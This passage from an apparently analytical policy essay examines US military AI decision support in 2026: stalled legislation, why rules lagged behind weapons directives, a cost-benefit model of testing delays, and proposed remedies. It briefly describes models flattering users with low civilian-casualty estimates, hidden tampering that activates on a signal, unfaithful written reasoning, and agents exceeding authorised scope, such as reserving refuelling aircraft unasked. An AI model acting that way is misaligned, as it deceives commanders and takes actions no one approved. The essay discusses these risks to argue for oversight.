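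None of this was law by mid-November. The House had passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise that Congress might take up by the end of the year. If no compromise passes by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress with Democratic majorities starts again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so much of his text could return.

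A bipartisan Senate bill from October would require reporting on the advanced commercial models the Pentagon already uses and create voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The 2026 act had already ordered a steering committee of senior officials to propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision-making" as AI becomes more capable. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and that by the end of June nothing public showed whether it had met.

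### Why the rules fell behind

Officials most often cite fear of China as their reason for moving fast. Hegseth told senators in April, "We absolutely have to stay ahead", and his January strategy accepted more risk to move faster. Annett (2026) similarly argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that acting at AI's pace brings more advantage than waiting for international norms.

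But the United States also competes with China in autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has had a directive on those since 2012. That competition therefore better explains why leaders loosened rules in 2026 than why decision support had so few rules to begin with.

The simplest explanation is that officials wrote the rules for weapons and treated human approval as a sufficient safeguard for everything else. When the Pentagon last revised the directive, in January 2023, ChatGPT was two months old and few officers had seen a language model draft a plan. Weapons are also easier to put under one organisation than decision support, which is spread through every headquarters. The Pentagon intends to establish a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

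Secrecy makes the problem harder to correct. Recent defence acts require the Pentagon to send Congress annual reports on the autonomous weapons it approves, and notices of waivers and changes to the directive. These provisions don't require reports on targeting software outside the directive. Legislators may therefore learn about a fault only after a disaster, and the findings on Minab remain unpublished. But secrecy does not prevent strict rules, since nuclear forces are even more secret and detailed procedures govern almost everything their crews do.

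Software is also hard to verify, though this matters more for treaties than for American rules, because the Pentagon can test its own software but an American inspector could not expect to examine a Chinese headquarters' software. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and a 1987 treaty banned only the first. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

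New models arrive much faster than the Pentagon evaluates them. Hegseth wants them in service within 30 days of release, while Congress allowed about 18 months for writing the standard assessment and two years for the first required results. A developer that released a model every three months would release eight in those two years.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer makes sense. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the wide range shows why a general reputation for accuracy is not enough. A headquarters could rerun the same tests automatically whenever a model changed. That would take staff and money, and the June memorandum made reliability one of its four aims without naming an office to pursue it or providing funds.

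The gap therefore seems to have opened because the old rules covered weapons, and widened because leaders chose speed over expanding the department's capacity to test.

### What delay costs

Supporters of faster adoption say that delay also harms people. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Radha Plumb and Michael Horowitz (2025) argue that validated tools save lives by helping commanders act sooner and more accurately. Plumb was formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also worked on the West Point study of cadets. They believe that how widely each military adopts AI will determine whether the United States or China wins the AI race.

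Their main example is a programme to link the data of US headquarters around the world. Operators worked directly with engineers, and the programme had a usable first version in 18 months and was deployed globally six months later. The regional centres that use such tools watch for missile attacks, so delayed information could lead to deaths at a base under fire. Plumb and Horowitz also mention less dramatic gains, such as predicting when aircraft need repairs and drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks.

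Deterrence is another argument for AI decision support. An enemy that expects US forces to find its launchers within minutes may decide not to fire them. That benefit depends on the enemy believing that the system works, and the threat could backfire if the enemy concluded that it had to shoot first.

The cost of waiting can be compared with the cost of a hidden fault. Suppose a command carries out 1,000 strikes a month and 2% of them hit the wrong target. A new tool would reduce that to 1% if it works, but a fault in it would raise it to 4%. Delaying the tool for a month of tests costs 10 extra mistaken strikes if it works. If it is faulty, the tests prevent 20 mistaken strikes for every month that the fault would have gone unnoticed. Let *q* be the chance that the tool works and *n* the number of months before anyone would have noticed a fault. Tests that reliably find the fault are worth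 the delay when

20*n*(1 − *q*) > 10*q*

If staff would notice the fault within a month, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above one in three. If they would take six months, testing is worthwhile when the chance is above about one in 13. Supporters are therefore right that testing can lead to more deaths than it prevents, especially for a tool whose mistakes show up at once. Staff can also reduce the harm from delay by running a new tool alongside the old method and comparing the results before relying on the new one.

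Plumb and Horowitz argue that AI can be adopted both quickly and responsibly, but their argument depends on the tools having been validated. It is a good reason to build tests that keep up with new models, but not much of a reason to waive tests. Their examples come from logistics, contracts and watching for attacks, where users can soon tell whether the software was right. A president who waits a day for better advice on whether to widen a war may lose an opportunity, but nobody can calculate how many lives would be saved by asking a model sooner.

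### What each remedy would change

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Commanders are already legally responsible, so the change would mainly help investigators know whom to ask and give the named officer more reason to look at the image. It would achieve much less if one officer were named for 1,000 targets a day. It would also miss people who acted earlier, such as whoever set the score that puts a person on a target list or whoever left an old record in a database. Naming them too would put responsibility closer to where such mistakes begin.

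Reliability standards would apply before a system reached a headquarters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want tests in realistic simulated battles, including ones with time pressure and a risk of escalation, because models can fail in ways that a simple accuracy score doesn't show. A model might learn to favor minor targets that are easy to confirm, or give a low estimate of civilian deaths because its users seem to want one. Ordinary testing could also miss an enemy's tampering if a model behaves normally until a particular signal appears.

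No standard could certify that a strategic recommendation is right, but one could require a model to give similar answers when asked the same question twice and to disclose when it has left out an option.

Monitoring after the tests would require a system to keep a readable record of its reasoning and actions so that reviewers could trace an error. The log of actions is more dependable than the written reasoning, which may not match how the model reached its answer.

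That log is essential for agents. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in tests at several companies. In a headquarters, an agent asked only for strike options might also reserve refuelling aircraft so that its preferred option would be ready. The enemy could see the aircraft move and take it as a sign of an attack that no commander had ordered. The agent would have gone beyond decision support while the staff still thought it was only giving advice. Limiting what an agent's account can do would prevent this more reliably than telling the agent to stay within its task.

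Training is cheaper and can start at once. It would teach operators how their systems fail and commanders what to ask before trusting a result. The West Point cadets considered how well an adviser had supposedly been tested, which helps only if the tests are honest. Training also can't give a reviewer more time. Staffs would need to practise analysis without the software, because Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who regularly defer to it may lose the ability to do the analysis themselves.

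Reporting incidents would help an armed force learn from its own near misses, which is the purpose of the Senate's proposed repository. Between states, reporting would mainly help after something had gone wrong. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms control, which sets limits, from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Governments can agree on confidence-building measures without settling how to verify software. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could become such a measure if it covers military systems, but it would not make an accident less likely.

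Of these remedies, only limits by level of decision address strategy directly. The Senate's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is a narrow example. Annett's more flexible proposal would require a person to approve decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, and let software do faster work under supervision. An air defence crew could then still act quickly. But someone would have to recognise which decisions risk escalation, and the lieutenant in the launcher war who misidentifies a nuclear missile doesn't know that his decision does.

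A complete ban on AI advice about war aims would be hard to enforce and would rule out some useful help, such as estimates of how long munitions will last. A Pentagon directive would not bind the White House, and a president might dispute Congress's power to limit whom or what he consults. A disclosure rule would be more realistic. It would require advisers to write down their own options before consulting a model, then tell the president which parts of the briefing came from software and what the software had left out. The rule would not stop an aide from asking a chatbot on his phone and presenting the answer as his own.
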